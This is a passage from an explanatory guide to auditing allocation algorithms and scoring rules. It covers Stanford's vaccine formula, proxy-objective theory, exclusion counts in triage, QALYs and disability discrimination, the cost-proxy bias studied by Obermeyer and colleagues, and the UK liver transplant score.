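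In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to choose which employees would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Stanford had more than 1,300 residents and fellows (doctors in training), many of them treating COVID-19 patients, and the formula selected seven. Palo Alto Online (2020) quoted these figures from a letter that the Chief Resident Council sent to hospital leaders on December 17.

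The formula put residents at a disadvantage without any rule against them. It was a set of handwritten rules with no machine learning, and the AI Incident Database lists its inputs as age, job and state guidelines. OneZero's *Black-Box Algorithms Shouldn't Decide Who Gets a Vaccine* explains that staff got extra points if their department had a high rate of positive COVID-19 tests. Residents rotate and generally do not belong to a single department, so the formula had no work location for them and they missed those points. Their age also counted against them. ProPublica's report, carried by Route Fifty as *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), gave the same two causes.

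An invented example can separate the two. Suppose staff get one point for every ten years of age, plus up to 10 points for infections in their department. A 62-year-old doctor who works from home but whose department earns 4 points scores 10.2. A 29-year-old resident who works on COVID-19 wards but has no department on file scores 2.9. If the hospital filled in the blank with the same 4 points, the resident would score 6.9 and still rank below the doctor because of age. If it used the 8 points earned by the wards where the resident actually works, the resident would score 10.9 and go first. The auditor should therefore rerun the ranking with the most accurate value available, since simply filling in the blank may not be enough.

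Giving points for age was defensible, since COVID-19 is more dangerous for older people. It was much harder to defend scoring an unknown location as no exposure, because residents were often highly exposed. Stanford apologized on December 18, and its replacement method gave more weight to exposure in clinical settings, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020). Comparing the draft list with the payroll by job title would probably have revealed the problem before anyone got a dose.

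Averaging data over large areas can also exclude people. California directed extra vaccine to disadvantaged areas but defined them by ZIP code, so a poor neighborhood inside a better-off ZIP code would not have appeared as poor in the data. The ACLU of Southern California estimated that using ZIP codes instead of census tracts, which are usually smaller, left out more than 2 million people in some of the state's neediest neighborhoods.

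### What optimization does to the things an objective omits

Stanford ran its formula once, and people noticed the result within days. A system that keeps optimizing can do more damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes $a_1, \dots, a_L$, each with a lowest possible value, or floor. True utility $U(a)$ increases with every attribute. Limited resources make a state feasible only if $R(a) \le 0$, where $R$ also increases with every attribute. At the resource limit, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. The optimizer's objective depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. The optimizer moves gradually through feasible states toward the highest possible value of that objective.

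Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the optimizer could lower it a little without reducing the objective. This would free resources to raise an attribute that the objective counts, so the state could not have been final.

The outcome might still be good overall, since the gains could outweigh the losses. The second theorem adds the condition that, for any utility level $u$, the set of states with $R(a) \le 0$ and $U(a) \ge u$ is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough up or down leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than $u$. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. When it does, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually brings true utility down to any level, however low, provided that the floor of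 some omitted attribute is low enough.

The attributes can also be the welfare of different people, as Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out. One of Neth's examples, originally about happiness and beauty, works just as well for two groups. Let $x$ and $y$ be the welfare of each group, with neither able to fall below 0, and let resources limit them to

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The highest total is about 6.64, with 3.32 for each group. Maximizing an objective that counts only the first group gives $x$ of about 4.25 and $y$ of 0. Total welfare then falls from 6 to 4.25 if both groups started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2, even though the second group loses everything.

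That second case is why omitting a group needs separate treatment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure harm by the utility of a single principal, the person or organization the system works for, and leave combining several people's preferences to future work. By that measure, the system has done some good. The first theorem already describes the harm to the omitted group, but that harm may never show up in total utility. An auditor should therefore track each group's welfare as well as the total.

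The theorems depend on their assumptions, and Neth criticizes the second theorem in particular. It covers only cases where the floor is low enough, and its condition rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Both theorems concern the long run and don't estimate how quickly the harm arrives. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also questioned how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

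The first theorem requires weaker assumptions and is more useful to an auditor, but it applies only when there is a trade-off, so that giving the omitted group less frees something the counted groups can use. Intensive care beds meet this condition when there is a queue. If an exclusion rule removes patient C, C's chance of survival drops immediately from 55% to a floor of 5%, the chance of surviving without a bed. A system that also planned staffing could spend years moving nurses away from clinics whose patients it did not count, until it reached the legal minimum.

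Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either holding the omitted attributes at their current level or having people revise the objective at regular intervals. Neth objects that the strongest version of this approach requires someone to measure things that were left out because they were hard to measure. If the objective omits a group of people, an auditor can at least start with a simple measurement by counting them.

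### Counting who drops out

The auditor should start by counting everyone who might need the resource, because a file of scored cases omits anyone excluded before scoring. The auditor then traces the path from need to ranking and lists every point where a person can drop out. Some people are excluded by written filters, such as a diagnosis, an age limit or a residence requirement. Others are excluded by the software, through a default value, a cutoff date, code that deletes incomplete records, or a merge of two databases that discards anyone who appears in only one. The list should also cover old rules that staff can still find, as in Alabama, and the separate plans of individual hospitals.

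The next step is to count how many people in each group remain after each point. In this invented example, 1,000 people need a ventilator during a shortage.

| Still in the process | Disabled people | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Need a ventilator | 200 | 800 |
| Appear in hospital records | 160 | 760 |
| Pass the exclusion criteria | 120 | 730 |
| Have complete data and get a score | 90 | 700 |
| Get a ventilator | 45 | 350 |

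Half of the scored patients in each group get a ventilator, so an audit of the scores alone would find no difference. But among everyone who needs one, about 23% of disabled people get one, compared with 44% of the others. The whole gap arises before scoring, and the exclusion criteria account for only part of it.

Counts like these depend on the order of the filters. If 30 patients have both dementia and kidney failure, whichever filter runs first removes all 30, and the other appears to exclude none of them. The auditor should report how many people each filter would remove by itself, and how many would be included again if the hospital dropped only that filter.

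A filter that removes many people may still be justified, since some of them might gain nothing from treatment. The auditor can test this by switching the filter off and scoring the people it excluded. If the score measures prognosis well and the excluded patients have a poor prognosis, nearly all of them will rank below the cutoff, and the hospital loses little by dropping the filter. If many rank above the cutoff, the filter is overriding the stated objective, and the hospital should have to justify it with evidence that the score does not capture.

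Missing-data rules need their own test because they are often poorly documented. The auditor takes a complete record, blanks one field at a time and records how the person's rank changes. A blank can lower or raise someone's priority. At Stanford, residents lost points if their location was blank, but if a hospital treats a missing lab result as normal, the patient's SOFA score falls and their priority rises. The auditor then counts the blanks in each field by group, because a rule that seems harmless for one record can have a large effect if most of the blanks belong to one group.

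People who never enter the data are the hardest to find, because the system's own records cannot reveal them. The auditor needs to compare those records with an outside list or estimate, such as a payroll, a census, a disability register or the records of care homes and ambulance services. Alabama's plan had a separate protocol for ambulance crews, so hospital records might have missed patients whom the crews had already turned away. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home may avoid a hospital that could reassign it, and a patient whose doctor has pressed them into refusing treatment may be recorded as having chosen freely. The auditor is more likely to learn of such cases from disability organizations and patients' families than from the database, and so should ask them before accepting the first row of the table.

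## Testing the unit of benefit: lives, life-years and QALYs

Once the data includes everyone who needs help, the auditor can check how the objective measures benefit. As the comparison of patients A and C showed, switching from lives to life-years or QALYs can change who has priority. Unlike the other two units, QALYs require someone to supply a quality score.

### Where quality scores come from

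NICE relies on a questionnaire called EQ-5D, which asks patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The older version offers three answers to each question, so it can describe $3^5 = 243$ states of health. The scores for these states come from a separate survey, in which members of the public, rather than the patients, imagine living in some of them.

The usual method is a time trade-off. A participant might compare ten years of severe pain and limited mobility with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the participant finds the two equally good. If that happens at six years, the participant's score for that health state is 6/10, or 0.6. Researchers average the scores across participants and use a statistical model to estimate scores for the states that nobody valued.

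Participants can also say that they would rather die at once than live in a particular state. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) explains how researchers turn such answers into negative scores. Suppose a participant is indifferent between 5 healthy years and 10 healthy years followed by 10 years in the state. Then $5 = 10 + 10q$, so the score $q$ is −0.5. Negative scores have no natural lower limit, so researchers usually cut them off at −1, a choice Schneider considers rather arbitrary. The UK scores for the older questionnaire rate 84 of its 243 states as worse than death.

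Those scores date from the 1990s, and NICE has since replaced them. Since August 27, 2026, it has used a version of the questionnaire with five answers per question, according to *EQ-5D population norms for England*. The new scores come from time trade-offs by 1,200 adults across the UK. They give relatively more weight to anxiety, depression and usual activities than the old ones did. An auditor therefore needs to know both which questionnaire and which set of scores a system uses.

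### From scores to a ranking

The QALYs gained from a treatment are the QALYs a patient can expect with it, minus the QALYs the patient can expect without it. If quality stays constant over time, the gain is

$$\Delta Q = T_1 q_1 - T_0 q_0$$

where $T_1$ and $q_1$ are the years of life and the quality score with treatment, and $T_0$ and $q_0$ are the same things without it.

In *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*, John, Millum and Wasserman (2016) illustrate this with an example in which paraplegia has a quality-of-life score of 0.55. Surgery would give Yin 40 years in full health instead of 40 years with paraplegia, a gain of 40 × 0.45, or 18 QALYs. Sam has an unstable ankle, which scores 0.8, so surgery would gain him 40 × 0.2, or 8 QALYs. Yin goes first, as most people would expect. The result is more troubling when two people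 need the same liver. Valentina would live 20 years in full health and gain 20 QALYs, while Deepak, who is paraplegic, would live just as long but gain only 11.

The same formula can be rearranged to separate the two kinds of benefit:

$$\Delta Q = q_0\,(T_1 - T_0) + T_1\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

The first term is the added years, valued at the patient's existing quality score, $q_0$. The second is any improvement in quality, multiplied by all the years the patient lives with treatment. A low $q_0$ shrinks the first term but allows a larger second term. QALYs can therefore favor disabled people when a treatment improves their quality of life, and disadvantage them when it only keeps them alive.

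The two-bed ward shows how this affects a ranking. Patients A and C have the same life expectancies and quality scores as before. Suppose B is older, with 7 years to live, and D is a young person with a permanent disability who would live another 35 years at a quality score of 0.5.

| Patient | Gain in survival | Years if the patient survives | Quality score | Life-years gained | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
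| A | 30 points | 20 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 60 points | 7 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| C | 50 points | 10 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 20 points | 35 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

If the hospital counts lives, B and C get the beds. If it counts life-years, D and A get them, and if it counts QALYs, A and B do. The two disabled patients, C and D, each get a bed under one of the first two units, but neither gets one under QALYs.

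### Ten treatments and a gap of 32 QALYs

A disabled patient can lose priority under QALYs because of a shorter life expectancy, a lower quality score or both. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* (Nielsen, 2025) gives an example that lets an auditor measure the effect of each factor. A health service can treat only one of two groups of ten people. One group has nine people without a disability and one with a disability, and the other has five of each. Treatment adds 20 years of life for people without a disability and 15 for people with one, and the quality score for a year with the disability is 0.8.

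| Unit | Nine without a disability, one with | Five without, five with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Life-years | 180 + 15 = 195 | 100 + 75 = 175 | 20 |
| QALYs | 180 + 12 = 192 | 100 + 60 = 160 | 32 |

The groups are equal when benefit is counted in lives. Counting life expectancy creates a gap of 20, and the quality scores add the other 12. Nielsen calls the effect of life expectancy quantitative discrimination and the effect of quality scores qualitative discrimination. "Discrimination" here means treating people comparatively worse because they belong to a group, whether or not that is wrong.

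The split depends on the order of calculation, because the two factors multiply. An auditor who applied the quality scores first would attribute 16 QALYs to quality and 16 to life expectancy. Starting with life-years is more useful, since it shows what would happen if the health service dropped the quality scores but kept counting life-years.

Nielsen argues that the 20 is easier to justify than the 12. One argument for this, from the philosopher Frances Kamm, is that someone whose only alternative to death is a life at 0.5 may reasonably want that life as much as another person wants a life at 1. But someone who can have only five more years may also want them as much as another person wants ten, so Kamm's argument would rule out counting years too. Nielsen instead argues that officials have no authority to decide how much a disability reduces someone's interest in staying alive, but they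 can recognize that more time is worth more to anyone. If two children are equally keen to play the piano, and one could play for ten years and the other for only one, it seems fair to give the first a piano without asking who plays better.

Critics could reply that some disabilities, such as being unable to walk, make life worse for anyone who has them. Nielsen accepts that people may want to be rid of a disability, but denies that officials can use this to measure how much those people want to go on living. This answer works better for choosing whom to save than for choosing which treatments to fund, because funding decisions require officials to put some value on relieving a disability.

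Counting years is not obviously fair either, because the shorter life expectancy may itself result from the disability. Tennessee's and Arizona's revised triage plans ruled out both effects by considering only short-term survival. Nielsen concludes only that qualitative discrimination is harder to justify than quantitative discrimination, which is compatible with rejecting both.

### The double jeopardy objection

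The best-known objection to QALYs, made by Harris (1987) in *QALYfying the value of life*, predates this distinction. Harris accepts QALYs for choosing between treatments for a single patient. Someone who would prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort should get the treatment that offers the healthy year. But he argues that a person facing three years of discomfort need not therefore agree to die so that a stranger can have one healthy year.

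Harris calls the result double jeopardy. An accident leaves someone with a poor quality of life, and she then misses out on a life-saving treatment because of her low score. In Harris's words, "along come QALYs and finish her off". Harris considers this unjust because two people may want equally strongly to go on living, but the objective gives one person's wish less weight.

Harris would count lives, and objects to both life-years and quality scores. In one example, six patients would each gain a year from treatment and a seventh, George, would gain seven years. George's operation costs as much as five of the others. The same money would therefore buy seven years for George or five years in total for other patients, so an objective that counts years or QALYs puts George first. Harris thinks this gives no value to the lives of the other patients.

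One difficulty with counting lives is that a patient who would gain a week counts as much as one who would gain 40 years, although Harris allows that very short extensions may not be worth having. John and colleagues add that it can be unclear what counts as saving a life once. If Ahmed needs seven procedures to live another 20 years and Belin needs one, a system that counts life-saving procedures could record seven lives saved for Ahmed and one for Belin. An auditor who finds "lives saved" in an objective should check what event the software counts and over what period.

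United States federal officials rejected, on antidiscrimination grounds, a plan by Oregon to ration care by QALYs. The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, renewed the objection in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019). According to ANCOR, an association of disability service providers, the central complaint is that QALYs place a lower value on treatments that extend the lives of people with disabilities and chronic illnesses. For a treatment that leaves the disability unchanged, this follows from the formula, since the second term is zero and the first is proportional to $q_0$. People dispute whether the lower value is unfair.

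### The replies

ICER, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, uses QALYs to assess the value of drugs in the United States. It agreed that nobody should use cost-effectiveness analysis to discriminate, but opposed the council's recommendation that policymakers stop using QALYs. It argued mainly that without a measure of how much a drug helps, manufacturers can charge what they like, and insurers respond by restricting access. ICER said this particularly hurts disabled people because they often need more care.

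That is a serious argument where a buyer can negotiate, since a limit on the price per QALY may make a drug cheaper without denying it to anyone. It has little force in an intensive care unit, where negotiation cannot produce another ventilator and a low score moves the patient down the list. Even for drugs, the argument supports measuring quality of life but does not show that a buyer should pay less for a year of a disabled person's life.

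*Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (Singer, McKie and colleagues, 1995) offers a more direct defense. It points out that QALYs usually favor people in poor health when a treatment improves quality of life, because those people have more to gain. It accepts that disabled people can lose when the treatment is life-saving, and asks what self-interested people would choose if they did not know which patient they would be. This is the "veil of ignorance" that John Rawls used to test principles of justice.

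John and colleagues work through such a choice between two 40-year-olds, one with a quality score of 1 and one with a score of 0.55. The hospital can save only one of them, who would then live another 40 years. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient would expect 20 more QALYs if the hospital saves the first patient and 11 if it saves the second. Tossing a coin would give 15.5. On these numbers, a self-interested person in that position would want the rule that maximizes QALYs.

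The answer is less clear when we compare whole lives, assuming that each patient has always had the same score. Under the QALY rule, the chooser has an even chance of a life worth 80 QALYs or one worth 22. Under a rule that saves the disabled patient, the two possible lives are worth 44 and 40. The QALY rule has the higher average, 51 against 42, but its worst outcome is much worse because the person with the lower quality of life also dies young. Rawls argued that people behind the veil would protect themselves against the worst outcome. The defense therefore depends on assuming that they would risk that outcome for the highest average, which is close to assuming that maximizing QALYs is fair.

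Harris (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*, rejected the defense. According to Pomona College's *QALYs and the original position*, one of Harris's replies was that everyone has an equal interest in continuing to live, so people behind the veil have no reason to prefer saving one patient over the other. The defenders' rejoinder, *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, traces the disagreement to the assumption that "not all lives are of equal value", which it describes as implicit in the QALY approach. An agency that adopts QALYs for life-saving treatment should be prepared to defend that assumption in public.

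Other defenders deny that the lower priority is a judgment about people. *The "Double Jeopardy" Objection to QALYs* (2014), a philosopher's blog post, argues that only the gain from treatment matters, not the patient's earlier condition. If a treatment restored everyone to full health, people who started out worse off would often have priority. This is true, but it does not help patients whose disability is permanent. The post accepts that they are less eligible for life-extending treatment and compares this to any other preference for larger benefits. But Harris's objection is that the size of the benefit should depend on what the patient stands to lose, and both patients stand to lose everything.

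### Why dropping the quality score is not enough

Giving every year of life a score of 1 would fix the unequal scores of Deepak and Valentina, but it would also make Yin's surgery worth nothing, because Yin's life would score the same with or without paraplegia. John and colleagues call this the QALY trap. A single scale that gives full value to extending a disabled person's life cannot also give value to relieving the disability.

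Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, show that the problem is not unique to QALYs. In their example, Alice and Beth are both 20 and will soon die without treatment. A hospital can give Alice 45 years of life but leave her blind (X), give Beth 60 years but leave her blind (Y), or give Beth 35 years with her sight (Z). After careful thought, Beth prefers Z to Y.

Choosing X over Y gives someone a smaller benefit for no apparent reason. Choosing Y over Z gives Beth the treatment she likes less and helps nobody else. Choosing Z over X gives Beth fewer years than Alice would have had, only because Beth would not be blind. To avoid all three problems, the hospital must have circular preferences: Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. It could then pay a little for each switch and end up with the option it started with. If a year lived with blindness counts as 0.5 QALYs, Z gives the most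 QALYs, with 35 against 30 for Y and 22.5 for X. Y gives the most life-years, although it is nobody's first choice.

Beckstead and Ord conclude that QALYs look more plausible once people see the alternatives. John and colleagues disagree. They think it can be right to choose a smaller benefit for someone who is worse off, and that Beth's preference between two treatments gives her no special claim to a resource that Alice also needs. The example shows that an auditor cannot expect any unit to satisfy everyone, but not that disadvantaging disabled people is the right drawback to accept, especially in triage, where treatment often only keeps a patient alive and the conflict with curing disabilities may not arise.

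### Whose valuations count

The size of the disadvantage depends on who does the scoring. *It's hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is*, a study of how people understand severe illness, explains that the main argument for asking the public is that public money pays for the care. Taxpayers and future patients should arguably have a say in what the health service buys.

People without a disability tend to underestimate how good life with one can be. Schneider suggests that they imagine the immediate loss and overlook everything that would stay the same. A Swedish survey asked about 45,000 people to value their own current health by time trade-off. In the resulting scores, the worst state was valued at 0.34, on a scale where death is 0.

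Schneider also objects that officials use what members of the public say about their own lives to make decisions about other people's treatment. A participant who says "I would rather die than be confined to bed" might be horrified to learn that the answer had helped to deny treatment to someone else.

When a patient's score is negative, the formula counts extra years of life as a loss. If a patient scores −0.1 and a free treatment would extend their life by ten years, the formula records a loss of one QALY, even if the patient enjoys life and wants the treatment. Averaging across patients can hide this. In another of Schneider's calculations, a treatment gives every patient ten more years and costs an extra £38,000 per patient, and the health service will pay up to £20,000 per QALY. With two patients who score 0.2 and 0.4, the treatment costs about £12,700 per QALY and gets funded. Adding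 a third patient at −0.1 raises the cost to about £22,800 per QALY, so none of the three gets it. If the third patient's score were 0, the cost would be £19,000 per QALY and all three would get it.

Some economists worry that disabled people report high scores because they have lowered their expectations, and so understate how much a cure would help them. Schneider replies that lowered expectations cannot justify negative scores, because it would be absurd to tell people who value their lives that they would be better off dead. This is a convincing argument against negative scores, but it is less decisive about whether a state should score 0.6 or 0.8.

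Scores also reflect how a society treats disabled people. John and colleagues cite the philosopher John Broome's remark that deafness is less bad for someone with internet access. If discrimination makes life with a disability harder, an accurate survey may produce a lower score, and the objective will then give less weight to the people who suffer the discrimination.

Asking disabled people would probably raise many scores, but the trade-off would remain. Suppose the score for paraplegia rose from 0.55 to 0.9. The liver transplant would gain Deepak 18 QALYs instead of 11, much closer to Valentina's 20. But Yin's surgery would gain only 4 QALYs instead of 18, and Sam's ankle treatment would now go first. Higher scores help disabled people who need treatment to stay alive, but can hurt those who want treatment for the disability itself. An auditor should therefore find out which kind of decision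 the system makes before recommending a different source of scores.

### What the published analyses show

In *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) constructed five scenarios in which treatment changed quality of life or survival, and compared the QALYs gained by disabled and nondisabled patients. They then looked for matching cost-effectiveness analyses of rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. In 9 of the 11 they found, the disabled subgroup did better on at least one measure: it gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or got a treatment that both worked better and cost less. They concluded that QALYs do not appear to inherently disadvantage disabled patients.

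This is useful evidence against the claim that QALYs always count against disabled people. Treatments for these diseases often relieve symptoms or prevent further decline, and the second term of the formula helps people with low scores in those cases. If a treatment raises one patient's score from 0.4 to 0.7 for ten years and another's from 0.8 to 0.9, the first gains 3 QALYs and the second 1.

However, the result has little bearing on treatments that extend life with a permanent disability. If a treatment gives two patients five more years without changing their quality of life, a patient with a quality-of-life score of 0.6 gains 3 QALYs and a patient in full health gains 5. This difference follows from the formula, so favorable analyses cannot remove it. Eleven analyses of three chosen diseases also cannot show how often health systems face this kind of decision. And a lower cost per QALY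 may reflect savings on a disabled patient's care, which would not improve the patient's position in a ventilator queue that ranks people by QALYs alone.

Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that gradually weakens the muscles and shortens life, is a much harder case for QALYs. *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2024) modeled a hypothetical treatment that delayed both decline and death, and compared 5-year-olds who could still walk with 13-year-olds who could not. The treatment delayed the disease equally in both groups, but at a limit of $150,000 per QALY, its highest cost-effective price was 98% lower for the older group. At a limit of $100,000 or less, it was not cost-effective for them even if it was free.

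Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells drugs for Duchenne and stands to gain if health systems pay more for such drugs, later designed and funded a similar analysis and employed several of its authors. The analysis used costs and quality scores from a published ICER model, with scores of 0.73 for the early stage of the disease and 0.21 after a patient loses the ability to walk. At $100,000 per QALY, a treatment that delayed decline for ten years without extending life was worth up to about $29,300 a year for patients who could still walk. A treatment that also delayed death was worth only about $18,900. The longer-lived patients gained more QALYs, but they spent more time in late stages of the disease, when their care was expensive and their scores were low.

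The figures can be used to roughly separate the two causes. For the 13-year-olds, delaying death alone gained 1.10 QALYs and added about $274,000 in care costs. At $100,000 per QALY, the benefit was worth $110,000, less than the care costs. If each added year counted at 0.851, the average score in the general population, the gain would be 5.20 QALYs, worth $520,000. At this limit, the benefit was therefore less than the care costs because of the low quality scores. At $50,000 per QALY, the benefit would be worth $260,000 even with the higher score, still less than the care costs.

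These treatments are imaginary, and some of their effects are medically unrealistic. The analysis does not show that any health system refused a particular drug. But anyone can check the arithmetic, regardless of who funded the analysis, and it shows how an objective can make survival look like a disadvantage. The analysis is compatible with the findings of Ma and colleagues because the two studies concern different kinds of benefit.

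### Which justifications the public accepts

Arguments about fairness might matter less if the public accepted some reasons for giving disabled patients lower priority. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* (Albertsen, Hallsson and Nielsen, 2025) tested this with 1,100 people in the UK. Everyone read about Adam and Bob, who both needed cataract surgery. Bob also had arthritis, and the hospital treated only Adam because treating Bob would be less cost-effective. Some participants also read that the hospital had emphasized one reason. Everyone then rated how wrong the decision was from 1 to 7.

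| Reason the hospital emphasized | Average rating of wrongness |
|---|---|
| None | 5.81 |
| Lower quality of life | 5.74 |
| Lower economic productivity | 5.70 |
| Less effective treatment | 5.62 |
| Shorter life expectancy | 5.55 |
| More expensive treatment | 5.52 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Respondents thought the decision was wrong whatever the reason, and the survey does not clearly show that they find life expectancy a better justification than quality of life.

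The design may have hidden some differences. Every version of the story already mentioned that arthritis reduces life expectancy, quality of life and employability, and the ratings were so high that a reason had little room to change them. Cataract surgery is also fairly cheap, so participants may not have seen why the hospital had to choose. In the ventilator survey by Wilkinson and colleagues, most people preferred patients who needed shorter treatment, which suggests that the public accepts some efficiency arguments when lives are at stake. An agency that wants to cite public support for its unit of benefit would need a survey about the decision its system makes.

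### Recomputing the ranking

In this step, the auditor ranks the same people three times, by lives, life-years and QALYs, and reports whose rank changes. Everything else stays fixed, including the predicted survival, the penalty for bed-days and the tie-breaking rule, so any change comes from the unit. The results for the two-bed ward are as follows.

| Unit the hospital maximizes | Patients treated | Expected lives saved | Life-years gained | QALYs gained |
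|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | B and C | 1.1 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Life-years | A and D | 0.5 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| QALYs | A and B | 0.9 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Optimizing for a unit produces the highest total of that unit, so an auditor can compare the totals to see what each choice gives up, but not to decide which unit is right. Counting life-years gains the most years but saves fewer than half as many people as counting lives. Switching from life-years to QALYs moves a bed from D, who is disabled, to B, who is not. With a larger set of patients, the auditor would report how many people in each group gain and lose a bed at each switch.

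For everyone who loses a place because of a quality score, the auditor should also calculate the score that would restore it. D gains 7 life-years and B gains 4.2 QALYs, so D needs a score above 4.2/7, or 0.6. If the public scores D's condition at 0.5 and people who live with it would score it at 0.7, D gets the bed only if the optimizer uses the second score. C would need a score above 0.84, so a modest correction would not help C.

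The discount rate needs a similar check because it can look like a technical detail but change who gets a bed. Many economic analyses give less weight to benefits that arrive later, which reduces the value of a long life expectancy. At 3% a year, D still has slightly more discounted life-years than C, 4.30 to 4.27. At 3.5%, C has more, 4.16 to 4.00, and gets the second bed.

NICE carried out a version of this exercise before changing its scores. According to ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), researchers recalculated 39 past decisions with the new scores and found substantial but uneven effects. NICE reported that cancer medicines became more cost-effective. Its equality assessment, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), lists ten treatments that became less cost-effective. None of the ten affected how long people lived, and the conditions they treated included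 migraine, plaque psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. Higher scores for ill health would produce this pattern because they make added years worth more and leave less room to improve quality of life.

NICE then looked for other patients who might lose by searching 214 recent appraisals, and found 29 more treatments that did not extend life. This extra search is worth copying because the first recalculation can reveal only the groups in its sample, and a change of unit will also affect people whose cases nobody has recalculated yet.

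## Testing what the model was trained to predict

Recomputing a ranking in lives, life-years and QALYs takes the system's predictions as given. But many systems are trained to predict something the organization already records, such as spending or deaths within a fixed period, instead of benefit, and they rank people by that prediction. This training target can lower a group's weight even if the model predicts it perfectly.

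Suppose $n_i$ is person $i$'s need for help, and only a fraction $r_i$ of that need shows up in the target. The model then learns to predict

$$y_i = r_i\, n_i$$

and ranking people by $y_i$ gives each unit of person $i$'s need a weight of $r_i$. For example, two patients each need $10,000 of care a year. One gets all of it, and the other can't take time off work for appointments and gets $7,000 of it. A perfect model of spending gives the second patient's need a weight of 0.7. More data would only bring the prediction closer to $7,000, and a standard accuracy test, which compares predictions with the target, would find nothing wrong.

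### Cost in place of illness

The best-known case comes from programs that give extra help to American patients with complex health needs. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for these programs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which predicted each patient's future health care costs.

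The researchers had the software's scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, so they could compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. They counted active chronic conditions and looked at test results, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, that show whether an illness is under control. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the program, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients.

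The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they had less access to care. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have approved the software.

The most quoted result, that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. It swapped healthier White patients just above the cutoff for sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally sick. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on different targets, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model of total cost and 26.7% for a model of chronic conditions. These results are a better estimate of what a new target achieves, because a real system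 has to predict illness before the outcome is known. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84%.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, points out that these findings come from one algorithm at one medical center and may not apply elsewhere. The size of the gap will vary with how unequal local access to care is, but the mechanism is more general and can operate even when the target is a diagnosis. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all significant predictors. None of them is relevant to stroke, but people who use a lot of health care have more of all three on their records, so a model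 that relies on them partly predicts who goes to the doctor.

Using chronic conditions as the standard is also open to reasonable objection, because the sickest patients are not always those a program can help most, as patient D in the two-bed ward showed. If a hospital runs its program to save money, cost may be closer to what it wants. An auditor can accept that purpose and still report that it makes patients who have trouble getting care count for less. The hospital then has to defend saving money as an objective and can't present the score as a measure of need.

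### A liver score with a five-year limit

A target can also miss part of the benefit because it covers too short a period. Since March 2018, the National Health Service has offered many donated livers in the UK according to a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists its aims as more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. For each liver, a computer calculates a score for every eligible patient from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

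The score is the difference between how long the patient would live with the liver and without it, but it counts only the next five years. If $S(t)$ is the predicted chance of being alive after $t$ years, then

$$\text{score} = \int_0^5 S_{\text{with}}(t)\,dt \;-\; \int_0^5 S_{\text{without}}(t)\,dt$$

The developers chose five years because they had little data on longer survival. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this choice makes the score depend almost entirely on the second term, which measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's first term is close to 4.5 years. The British Liver Trust tells patients that the health service considered three goals (need, use of the liver, and benefit)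 and chose benefit, but in practice the formula mostly ranks by need.

Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, and the years they would gain after the fifth don't count. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Expected years out of the next five, with one | 4.5 | 4.5 |
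| Score | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Total expected years without a transplant | 5 | 2.5 |
| Total expected years with one | 30 | 14 |
| Lifetime gain | 25 | 11.5 |

The older patient gets the liver although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years of life. Each year the younger patient would gain counts about 18% as much as a year the older patient would gain.

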